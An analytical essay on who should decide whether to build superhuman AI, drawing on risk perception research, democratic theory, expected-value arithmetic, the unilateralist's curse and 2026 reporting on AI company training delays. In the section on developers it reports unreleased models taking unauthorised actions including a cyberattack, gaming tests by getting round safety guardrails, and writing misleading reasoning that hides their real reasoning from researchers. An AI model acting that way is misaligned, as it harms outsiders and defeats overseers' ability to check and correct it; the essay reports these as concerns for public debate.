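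In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared its experts' views of environmental dangers with the public's. The public's five greatest worries about health included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites, none of which the experts considered a high risk. The public worried least about indoor air pollution and radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses, but the experts ranked both high. The agency noted with concern that its policies and budget seemed to follow the public's priorities rather than its experts'.

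Sunstein (2001) used this comparison in *The Laws of Fear* to argue that governments should usually follow the evidence and not public opinion. Slovic took his own research as a sign that laypeople have a richer idea of risk than experts do, but Sunstein reviewed it and thought much of it showed that laypeople were simply mistaken. In one of Slovic's rankings of 90 hazards, for example, smoking came ninth and marijuana 85th. Dread, fairness and voluntariness can hardly explain so large a difference. People may simply have believed that smoking kills many users and marijuana very few.

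Sunstein also described how such mistakes spread. Suppose Sarah believes that a chemical is dangerous, and John, who has no opinion, trusts her and adopts her view. Frank then meets two worried people and goes along with them, although only Sarah formed her view independently. Sunstein calls this an informational cascade, and it removes the independence that the jury theorem requires. Politicians are especially likely to join a cascade, because they lose votes by seeming indifferent to a popular fear.

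People sometimes come to agree with the experts once they see a precaution's drawbacks. Parents in New York demanded that the city remove asbestos from its schools, although experts thought the risk was very small. When the work kept the schools closed for weeks, the parents turned against it. Sunstein takes the example from Howard Margolis and agrees with him that people's judgments depend heavily on which drawbacks and benefits they notice.

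Stephen Breyer, a judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, made a similar case in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). One of his examples was a waste dump in New Hampshire that was already clean enough for children to eat a little of its soil on 70 days a year. The government wanted a company to spend another $9.3 million to raise this to 245 days, but the site was a swamp and no children played there. Breyer proposed a small body of specialists from many fields who would move money from minor risks to major ones. Sunstein cites research suggesting that better priorities could save tens of thousands of American lives, tens of billions of dollars, or both. If so, people die because policy follows mistaken public opinion on risk, including many who never shared that opinion.

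In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people have a right not to lose their freedom to an incompetent decision. If a jury ignored the evidence and convicted on a whim, he says, even a guilty defendant could fairly object. He argues that elections also put people's lives and freedom at stake, and that most voters know too little to decide well. He therefore favours trying epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, which might mean giving extra votes to people who pass a test of basic political knowledge.

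Breyer's specialists would have much less power than Brennan's voters, since elected politicians could overrule or abolish them. Most democracies already accept such arrangements, including independent central banks and drug regulators. Brennan's principle is also a problem for anyone who would leave AI to its developers, because if a company's directors took a grave risk carelessly or in bad faith, the people they endangered could make the same complaint as the defendant.

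### Guardianship and nuclear weapons

The political scientist Robert Dahl used "guardianship" to mean rule by people who are supposed to know best and whom the public cannot remove. Plato defended the idea in *The Republic*, and Dahl thought it was democracy's most persistent rival. He tested it on nuclear weapons, where the case for it should be strongest because few subjects are more technical and none has larger consequences.

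In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture adapted from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) argued that a good guardian would need technical knowledge of what each policy would do, moral understanding of which results are worth pursuing, and the will to pursue the public's good instead of the guardian's own. Training in missiles or physics supplies only the technical knowledge. A strategist has no special insight into whether it is right to threaten cities to prevent a war, and Dahl suspected that years of working on such plans could dull a person's moral sense.

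Dahl illustrated the limits of expertise with a choice between two strategies. Under the first, nuclear war is fairly unlikely but would kill nearly all Americans. Under the second, war is more likely but would kill about a quarter of them. Dahl gave no exact probabilities, but if the chances of war were 10% and 40%, the expected toll would be about a tenth of the population in both cases (0.1 × 1 and 0.4 × 0.25). An expert may be able to supply these numbers, but choosing between the strategies means deciding whether a smaller chance of destroying the nation is worse than a larger chance of a terrible loss that it would survive.

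Dahl also doubted that the experts were as good on technical matters as they seemed. In the 1970s American planners fitted missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. Critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. By the time of Dahl's lecture the Pentagon was proposing that both sides return to single warheads. As late as 1982, the centre that would warn of an attack on North America had no reliable emergency power supply. These examples show that experts can miss what common sense would notice. They don't show how often this happens because, like other famous cases of expert failure, they leave out the times when the critics were wrong.

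Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to catch, because outsiders cannot correct a judgment they are not allowed to see. Arms Control Wonk (2016) quotes an early essay in which Dahl complained that secrecy over atomic energy gave a few people control over decisions that mattered greatly to many others.

Dahl's argument is much stronger against permanent rule by experts than against Breyer's proposal. Dahl himself noted that a legislature can take back power it has delegated to an agency, while people who have handed power to guardians can recover it only by revolution. His historical evidence also comes from authoritarian regimes that claimed to know the common good, so it has little bearing on an agency that must answer to a parliament and the courts.

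### Knowing better and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund grants that some people know better than others how to govern, but argues that this does not put them in charge: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor who knows that an operation would save a patient's life still has no right to perform it if the patient is a competent adult who refuses. Estlund calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

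Estlund holds that political power must be justifiable in terms acceptable to every reasonable point of view. He argues that rule by the educated fails this test because reasonable people can refuse to trust an educated group that may share biases nobody has yet identified. Research on risk gives this worry some support, since even scientists' judgments of danger vary with their sex and employer. A panel chosen only for its knowledge could have such leanings too.

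Brennan replies that he needs to show only that incompetent people have no right to rule others, not that competent people have a right to rule. This would weaken the public's claim, but it leaves open what should happen when nobody has a clear right to decide. For a risky technology, much depends on whether the default is to go ahead or to wait. Someone who takes Brennan's principle seriously should probably prefer waiting if the danger is great, because going ahead forces the risk on other people.

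Estlund's objection would apply even to an adviser that was nearly always right. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, considers a superhuman AI with limited governing powers, which might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human guardian could have. Rost still finds that the arrangement would fail four of six conditions for acceptable government, largely because citizens could not follow the system's reasoning or check its work. Theories of government have always assumed that rulers and citizens have broadly similar minds. An official who cannot judge an AI adviser's performance cannot tell when to dismiss it, so even delegated power could become permanent in practice.

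### Values or errors?

Sunstein wanted governments to respond "to people's values, not to their errors". He thought it reasonable to look beyond the number of deaths and give extra weight to deaths that involve great suffering, dangers that are hard to avoid and risks that fall on children. The EPA did something similar when it considered limits on arsenic in drinking water. In one version of its calculation, it added 7% to the monetary value of reducing the risk because people had not chosen the exposure and could not control it.

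Sunstein's later book, *Laws of Fear* (2005), recommended giving more power to experts whom politicians could not easily influence. In a review of it, *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argued that people's values cannot be neatly separated from their errors about risk. They held that worldviews shape what people fear, so those who distrust business tend to find industry dangerous, while those who admire free enterprise tend to find it safe. An official who corrects the public's estimate of the danger from pollution may therefore also be taking a side in a dispute about how people should live.

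In *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), Kahan accepted that experts may know the size of a risk better than the public does, but argued that they have no special skill in choosing which vision of society the law should express. He and his colleagues also offered a defence of Sunstein, writing that leaving decisions to technical analysis could keep bitter conflicts over ways of life out of the law, even if it does so by hiding what is at stake.

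Sunstein replied that much of this cultural disagreement results from the ordinary limits of human reasoning. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that anyone committed to democracy cannot simply dismiss public views on that ground. The dispute led to an experiment, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, as Kahan recalled in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016). Participants saw invented results for a skin cream. Of the people who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The 223 makes the cream look effective, but only 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of non-users.

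People who were good with numbers were more likely to see this. When other participants saw the same figures presented as the effect of a handgun ban on crime, skill with numbers helped them much more if the correct answer suited their politics. As in Kahan's study of opinions on climate, better reasoning did not reliably remove a cultural bias.

This is good evidence that values affect what people believe, but those beliefs are still about facts, not values. A law based on a liberal's or a conservative's misreading of the figures on guns would still fail to reduce crime. Sunstein is right that governments have no duty to act on such mistakes.

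His principle is hard to apply, though, because officials would have to know what people would want if they had the facts right. An expert who can correct someone's mistaken belief about arsenic may not know what that person would then choose. Cost-benefit analysts try to infer this from what people pay for safety. If workers accept an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of death each year for an additional $100, the analyst values preventing one death at $10 million. But someone who accepts higher pay for a dangerous job might still refuse to let a company expose their children to the same danger. In surveys, some people refuse to put a price on public goods, and analysts often discard their answers.

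### Where fact ends and value begins

A simple calculation shows how people can agree completely about a danger and still want opposite decisions. Let p be the probability that building superhuman AI ends in disaster, B the value of success and L the loss from disaster, both compared with not building it. The expected value of going ahead is positive when

(1 − p) × B − p × L > 0

Multiplying out gives B − pB − pL > 0, so B must be greater than p × (B + L). Dividing by B + L gives the highest acceptable probability of disaster:

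p < B / (B + L)

Suppose two people both put the probability of disaster at 5%. One thinks a disaster would be nine times as bad as success would be good, and the other thinks 99 times as bad.

| Loss from disaster | Highest acceptable p | Expected value at p = 5% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 9B | 10% | 0.95B − 0.45B = 0.5B | Go ahead |
| L = 99B | 1% | 0.95B − 4.95B = −4B | Do not |

No forecaster could settle this disagreement, because the two people already accept the same forecast. At other values of L, the forecast can matter. The 2022 tournament's medians for extinction from AI were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. If L is less than about 32 times B, both estimates favour going ahead. If L is more than about 262 times B, both favour stopping. Between those values, the superforecasters' estimate favours going ahead and the experts' favours stopping, so it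 would be very useful to know which group is right.

B and L depend on facts as well as values. How many diseases superhuman AI would cure and how many people a disaster would kill are questions of fact. How to weigh a longer life for some against the death of others is a question of value, and so is whether extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths because it also prevents all later generations. The comparison with not building also depends on facts, such as whether a rival would build the system anyway. Experts can therefore help estimate p, B and L, but their training does not teach them how to combine the results.

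### How much evidence is enough?

Values also enter before the calculation, when a scientist decides whether the evidence is good enough to state a conclusion. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain, so how much evidence a scientist requires should depend on how bad a mistake would be. A factory should demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

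The formula for going ahead also applies to declaring a product safe. Let F be the loss from declaring a dangerous product safe and A the loss from declaring a safe product dangerous. Declaring a product safe has the lower expected loss only if the probability that it is dangerous is below A / (A + F). If a false reassurance is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the limit is 5%. A scientist who reports "safe" without giving a probability has used a limit of this kind, perhaps without noticing.

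Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report probabilities and let others decide. This is good advice for AI companies, since publishing their estimates of danger would leave more of the decision to the public than only announcing that a model is safe. But Rudner had anticipated the objection, pointing out that before reporting a probability of 5%, a scientist must decide that the evidence for that number is good enough.

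Heather Douglas showed in 2000 how such decisions arise during technical work. Researchers had fed dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, to rats and examined slices of their livers for tumours. Some slices were hard to classify, and pathologists who later looked at the same slides counted different numbers of cancers. Classifying the doubtful cases meant choosing which error to make more likely, a false alarm or a false reassurance. Someone who tests an AI system faces the same choice when its behaviour could be a harmless error or an attempt to deceive.

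Douglas thinks scientists may use their values to help decide how much evidence to demand, but must never treat those values as evidence. A company that wants to sell a model has a reason to hope it is safe, but that hope is not evidence about the model. If values help set the standard of evidence, people who may be harmed have an interest in how testers treat doubtful cases, even if they could not do the testing themselves.

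### Imposing a risk on someone else

Expected value adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Suppose a factory brings its owners benefits worth 100 and exposes a neighbour to a risk with an expected loss of 20. The total is 80 whether or not the owners pay the neighbour anything. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that this is the wrong test when one person puts another in danger. A person who takes a risk for their own benefit can weigh the possible gain against the possible loss, but the owners' gain does not cancel the neighbour's loss.

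Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. Taken strictly, this would forbid driving, since every driver slightly endangers pedestrians. He allows exceptions when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Pedestrians accept some danger from cars, and in return they can use the roads themselves and buy food that lorries deliver.

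On this view, superhuman AI would not be justified just because its total benefits outweighed its total risks. Each person has their own B and L, and so their own highest acceptable probability of disaster. A 75-year-old investor with a fatal illness might gain enormously from a cure and have only a few years to lose. A healthy 20-year-old in a poor country might lose 60 years and have little assurance of sharing in the wealth. Hansson's test would allow the technology only with some guarantee that the benefits reached the people who bore the danger. The test also leaves much to judgment, because people disagree about what a fair system is.

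A more demanding answer is that nobody may impose a serious risk on people who have not consented to it. Medicine applies this rule to research on competent adults, but it cannot work in the same way for a risk that everyone shares. If one person in a million refused, about 8,000 people worldwide would each have a veto. The rule would also block new power plants, vaccination campaigns and most air travel. And it would favour existing practices, however dangerous, because only changes would need everyone's agreement.

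Consent still matters where unanimity is impossible. Instead of calling a risk "involuntary", which is vague, Sunstein suggests asking whether people know about it and how hard it would be for them to avoid it. Someone worried about pesticides can often buy food grown without them, but someone worried about superhuman AI could not avoid the danger. The case for giving people a say in whether a risk exists is stronger when the risk is harder to avoid.

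A majority vote is the usual substitute for unanimous consent, but a majority can also impose risks unfairly. If 60 people each gain 1 from a waste dump and 40 neighbours each lose 10, a selfish majority will approve a plan that leaves the group 340 worse off overall. For this reason, democracies protect some rights from majorities. Unlike the waste dump, a risk of extinction would also endanger the voters who approved it. They could still accept more danger than the minority wanted, and they might expect a larger share of the benefits.

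### Who should have a vote?

Many democratic theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have some say in it, a view known as the all-affected principle. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (van Buuren, 2025) applies this principle to nuclear weapons. Their use would harm people far beyond the country that owns them, so even a perfectly democratic vote inside that country would leave out most of those affected. Van Buuren concludes that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy, although governments could make their nuclear policies much more democratic than they are now.

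Some of this applies to superhuman AI. Even a unanimous American vote would leave out the people at risk who live outside the United States, about 96% of the total. But one common defence of leaving nuclear decisions to a few people is weaker for AI. Governments let a single leader order a launch because they might have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles. Van Buuren notes that even a nuclear first strike usually allows more time, and that in 1985 the United States expected to have two or three days to decide on one if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. Training a frontier model takes much longer than that, and developers decide to start even earlier.

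The all-affected principle is hard to apply because nobody can list the people a decision will affect before knowing what the decision will be. Including everyone it might affect would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly every decision, from American interest rates to Brazilian forestry. This objection is weaker when the decision concerns a technology that could kill or enrich people in every country. It is also unclear how much say each person should have. Giving each government one vote would give Iceland as much influence as India, and many governments do not represent their citizens.

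Future people cannot vote. They might have the most to lose from extinction, because they would never exist, though some philosophers doubt that failing to exist harms anybody. They might also have the most to gain from cures and wealth. Present voters can try to consider their interests, but no election will show whether they succeeded. The all-affected principle is therefore better at showing that a company or country lacks the right to decide alone than at showing who does have the right to decide.

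### Does building superhuman AI need permission?

In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue AGI, which they define as AI that matches or exceeds the median human at every cognitive task. They complain that public debate has been about rules for how companies develop AI and has skipped the earlier question of whether people want AGI. They argue that because AGI could transform everyone's life, it is undemocratic for a few companies to pursue it on their own. The world's restraint on human cloning shows that societies can decline a technology.

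Lazar and Pascal also distinguish democratic input from democratic control. A company that invites the public to comment on a model's behaviour still chooses the questions, and it can ignore the answers when investors want something else. They therefore favour strong public oversight and a large publicly funded programme to develop AI in the public interest.

Safe AGI would not remove their worry. If an AI system governed better than people, voters would be tempted to let it administer rules, then choose priorities, and finally make most decisions. Nobody would need to seize power, because people would hand it over gradually. This would lead to the guardianship Dahl feared, with an AI system as the guardian.

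Lazar and Pascal call private development of AGI "self-evidently undemocratic", but it isn't self-evident. No electorate voted on the steam engine, the contraceptive pill or the internet before people built them, and few would call all three undemocratic. A legislature that could forbid a technology and doesn't has arguably chosen to allow it, though perhaps not carefully. Their argument is stronger if it rests on how large the danger is and how hard it would be to reverse. A parliament can regulate an engine after seeing what it does, but it may be too late to regulate an AI system once it has escaped human control.

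Some researchers go further and say that developing superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent would be an impermissible imposition, as Rost reports. Taken literally, this demand fails for the same reason as requiring universal consent to any other risk. A more workable version would require broad approval through institutions that represent most of the world's people. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from technology, proposed something close to this in a 2025 statement. It called for prohibiting superintelligence until there was both broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support. More than 133,000 people have signed the statement, according to Rost. Requiring both makes sense because scientists are better placed to judge safety and the public has to live with the result. But the proposal leaves open how much agreement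 would be enough and who would measure it.

Opponents answer that people would die during a delay whom AI could have saved. About 60 million people die each year. If superhuman AI would halve that number, a one-year delay would mean roughly 30 million more deaths. A 0.375% chance of extinction would cause the same number of expected deaths in a population of eight billion. On these figures, if we count only people alive today and treat all deaths alike, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

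Counting future generations changes the result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, if all possible future lives count, lowering the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. The economist Charles Jones found in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) that the acceptable risk depends heavily on how much people who are already well off gain from becoming richer, and that AI that greatly lengthened lives could justify a much larger risk than AI that only raised incomes. The benefits lost by waiting are therefore a serious argument against delay, but they cannot show that developers should hurry without an estimate of how much a delay would improve safety and a judgment about whose lives count.

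The other main objection to requiring permission is that research should be free unless there is a good reason to stop it. The policy analyst Adam Thierer argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be able to experiment with new technologies by default, and that society can deal with most problems when they appear. This approach has served many technologies well. Officials get the blame if an invention they approved harms someone, but seldom if a useful one never appears, so they have reason to be too cautious. A licensing body could also come to serve the largest companies, which can afford to comply and would welcome fewer competitors.

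Thierer makes an exception where there is a compelling case that an invention would cause serious harm. Governments already require licences for nuclear reactors and approval for human trials of new drugs, even when the research is private, because both can endanger people who had no part in the decision. The argument for freedom is strong for the great majority of AI research, which threatens nobody on that scale. For superhuman AI, it depends on whether the evidence of danger is already strong enough to justify an exception, and on whether society could correct a mistake afterwards.

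## What happens when the developers decide?

In December 2026, AI companies mostly decide for themselves which models to train, how to use them internally and whether to release them. Anthropic has postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and no regulator asked it to. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), said the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). No incident had prompted the delay.

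OpenAI has the same freedom. During the summer, unreleased models from both companies took unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated. But OpenAI told reporters in September that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

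The US government can intervene. According to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June and then restricted OpenAI's. But a company can still use a withdrawn or restricted model internally and train the next one, and existing laws leave most of these decisions to developers. Hendrix (2026) noted in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that in September President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins".

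Some people inside the companies think the strongest models should never be released outside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, since the models involved were unreleased. Decisions about training and internal use can endanger outsiders as much as a release can, though outsiders may not know about them.

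### How much time does a voluntary delay buy?

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thought this slightly too low in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Both assessments can be right, because Amodei was comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals. Anthropic has delayed one training run but not the research behind it, so the run that starts in January can use whatever its researchers discover in the meantime.

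Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days. These waits add up with each new generation of models, but researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the effect in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

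| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

All of these numbers come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is not independent evidence. It seems safer to conclude only that a short wait after every model causes more delay than postponing one training run.

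Six weeks of security work might also prevent a theft, even if it does not delay superhuman AI. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

Some critics consider all this far too little. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50. After the second essay, he raised the proposed speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Lifland wants companies to pause their research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China.

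Amodei rejects a pause but writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that it could build AI safely. He doesn't specify what evidence would lead the company to stop, and the people building the system would judge that evidence.

### What insiders believe

Jacob Coxon, who had researched model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Nolan reported that two people still at Anthropic publicly supported some of his claims. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote in a personal capacity that employees are more worried the more senior they are.

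Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a vaguer outcome than extinction.

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objected that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. (She also shortened Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which makes his claim much more alarming.) She is right that nobody has measured this risk. But the number still reflects what Hubinger believes, and a company whose head of alignment science believes this owes the public an explanation of why it is going ahead.

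In terms of expected value, accepting a 10% chance of disaster makes sense only if the loss would be less than nine times the gain. Few people who think extinction would be the worst event in history could accept that ratio. Most insiders who continue the work seem instead to compare building the system themselves with somebody else building it.

The insiders' reasons are more informative than their percentages. Mills's sources described two problems. First, companies train models partly by trial and error, rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models become better at cheating on the tests, sometimes by getting round safety guardrails. Second, researchers used to catch this cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but the most advanced internal models sometimes leave out their real reasoning or write a misleading version of it. If the sources are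 right, a good test result is weaker evidence of safety for a strong model than for a weak one.

It is hard to tell how common these worries are, because Mills spoke to more than two dozen people and the two companies employ thousands. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers from frontier companies and universities, found them divided over the risks of letting AI improve itself. A larger group, 1,386 employees of frontier companies, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July. They wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace.

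### The unilateralist's curse

Letting each developer decide alone would be risky even if they all wanted only what was best for humanity. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, the step happens if the most optimistic of them favours it, and that person has probably overestimated its value.

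Suppose five developers are considering a project whose true value to the world is −1. Each estimates this value with an error drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Each developer has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead, since this requires an error greater than +1. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five decline is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so there is a 58% chance that at least one goes ahead. With ten developers, that chance would be 82%.

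If the five voted instead, a majority would favour the project only 3% of the time. If they acted on the average of their estimates, they would go ahead about 1% of the time. The developers are equally well informed and well meaning in every case, so the difference comes entirely from how they combine their judgments.

Real developers read the same research and hire from the same universities, so they probably make some of the same errors. The table shows how shared errors change the result.

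| Errors of the five developers | A given developer favours the project | At least one does | A majority does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16% | 58% | 3% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 16% | 41% | 11% |
| Identical | 16% | 16% | 16% |

When developers tend to make the same errors, the curse is weaker, but a majority of them is also less reliable, as with Condorcet's voters. Only someone with different information or assumptions could correct a mistake that all five make.

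The same arithmetic is a reason not to give everyone a veto. If the project's true value were +1, the five would wrongly reject it 58% of the time if any one of them could block it, but only 3% of the time if they decided by majority vote.

Something like the curse happened in 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep quiet about evidence that splitting uranium releases spare neutrons, which might make a bomb possible. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its results. Within weeks, German scientists alerted their government.

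Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that someone who is alone in favouring a step take the others' reluctance as evidence against it and act as the group would. This is sensible advice for scientists who trust one another, but AI companies would find it harder to follow because they compete and keep their assessments secret.

### Would a rival do it worse?

The companies' main argument for continuing is that less careful people would otherwise build superhuman AI first. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understand the dangers but are "locked in a race to get there first" for this reason.

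The argument can be right, but it depends on how joining affects the race. Suppose a careless company would have a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one 5%. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 15%. If it joins and is equally likely to finish first, the risk falls to 10%. But if competition makes both companies hurry and raises each one's risk by half, the overall risk is 15% again. Several companies may also each believe they are the careful one.

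Amodei replies that a careful leader can improve its rivals. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Nobody outside the companies has measured which effect is larger.

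Conitzer (2026) uses game theory in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* to analyse a similar choice, in which two parties each decide whether to let AI start designing its own successors. He argues that researchers don't yet have even a clear framework for thinking about how that process would turn out.

### Who joins, who profits and who knows

People who think that building superhuman AI is a terrible idea seldom apply for jobs building it, and some who change their minds leave, as Coxon did. This can make a company's staff far more favourable to the work than equally qualified people elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people assess a project with a true value of −1, with the same independent errors as before, and only those who think it worthwhile join. A poll of the roughly 159 who join would find that all of them mistakenly favour the project, with an average estimate of its value of about +0.5.

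AI companies also attract people who worry about AI and hope to make it safer, which may be why some of Anthropic's staff give such high estimates of the danger. Staff can still be a biased sample on whether the work should go ahead, because people who thought it indefensible don't work there.

Developers also have a financial reason to continue. In September Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a potential market of $30 trillion. Anthropic went public in November. Some staff at frontier companies told Mills they feared that executives would put profit before safety.

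Financial interest would normally make people play down a danger, as it may have done among industry toxicologists. But Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction is far higher than the superforecasters' 0.38%, even though theirs covered the rest of the century. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation that would favour it, and calling a product dangerous can make it sound powerful. But these motives seem a poor explanation for a researcher's resignation, or for anonymous complaints that embarrass the company. Money is more likely to influence what people do about a danger they already believe in, by making the reasons for carrying on seem stronger than they are.

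Developers do have information that nobody else has. Outsiders learned about the misleading reasoning in unreleased models because employees talked to a journalist, and a decision made without such evidence could easily be worse. If it explains why senior staff are more worried, it is also a reason for outsiders to worry more. (Another possible explanation is that people who joined early, when AI safety was a smaller and stranger field, were more worried to begin with.)

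Developers' inside knowledge is a good reason to consult them, but it doesn't show that they should decide alone, because they can share what they know. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. That access, if real, weakens the claim that only insiders can judge, but outsiders have less reason to accept the company's judgment if it restricts what they can see.

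### The people exposed and the people responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 24 risks from AI, conducted in late 2025 with 272 AI experts. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how vulnerable various groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for addressing it. AI users and other affected people typically scored 4 to 5 for vulnerability but 2 to 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 3 to 4 for vulnerability and 4 to 5 for responsibility. Governments and regulators also scored 4 to 5 for responsibility. Companies that supply computing power and data scored 2 for vulnerability on most risks.

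Saeri and colleagues describe this mismatch as a moral hazard, meaning that someone has reason to take larger risks because others bear much of the harm. If an early release earns a company 10 and causes an expected harm of 30, of which the company bears 5, the company gains 5 while society as a whole, including the company, loses 20. Airline passengers also depend on engineers they never meet, but compulsory standards and legal liability give the engineers' employers reason to be careful. The equivalents for AI are new or missing.

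The mismatch takes a different form for human extinction, because the developers would die too. A selfish developer would still weigh a chance of great wealth against only the loss of their own life, ignoring the lives of the other eight billion people.

The study defined responsibility as a combination of an actor's ability to reduce a risk, its duty to do so and the extent to which it causes the harm. High responsibility in this sense doesn't mean a right to decide. A factory that pollutes a river would score high on all three, but few people would conclude that it should choose the pollution limit.

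The study's estimates of catastrophe also need careful reading, because "catastrophic" included financial losses above $100 billion, which Hurricane Katrina exceeded in 2005. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. They put competition between developers, one of the 18, at about 17%. They thought practical, cost-effective precautions would lower this to 7%, so they apparently didn't regard a dangerous race as inevitable.

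### Setting fire to the atmosphere

Insiders have judged a possible risk to everyone before. In July 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley to plan the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the explosion could heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction might spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon concluded that such a reaction was extremely unlikely.

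Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in detail in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot gas loses it as radiation. They deliberately overestimated how readily nitrogen would fuse, and still found that the losses were greater at every temperature they considered, by a factor of at least about 1.6. But they called for more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

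Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe rejected this story and said the disaster was impossible. If Compton's limit was real, it allowed about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people, almost none of whom knew the question had come up. By the time of the test, the original reason for hurrying was gone because Germany had surrendered two months earlier.

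The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but a later mistake shows that they could have been wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because one form of lithium that they had assumed would hardly react did react. The fallout made Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill, and one of the crew died.

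### Colliders and Kent's objection

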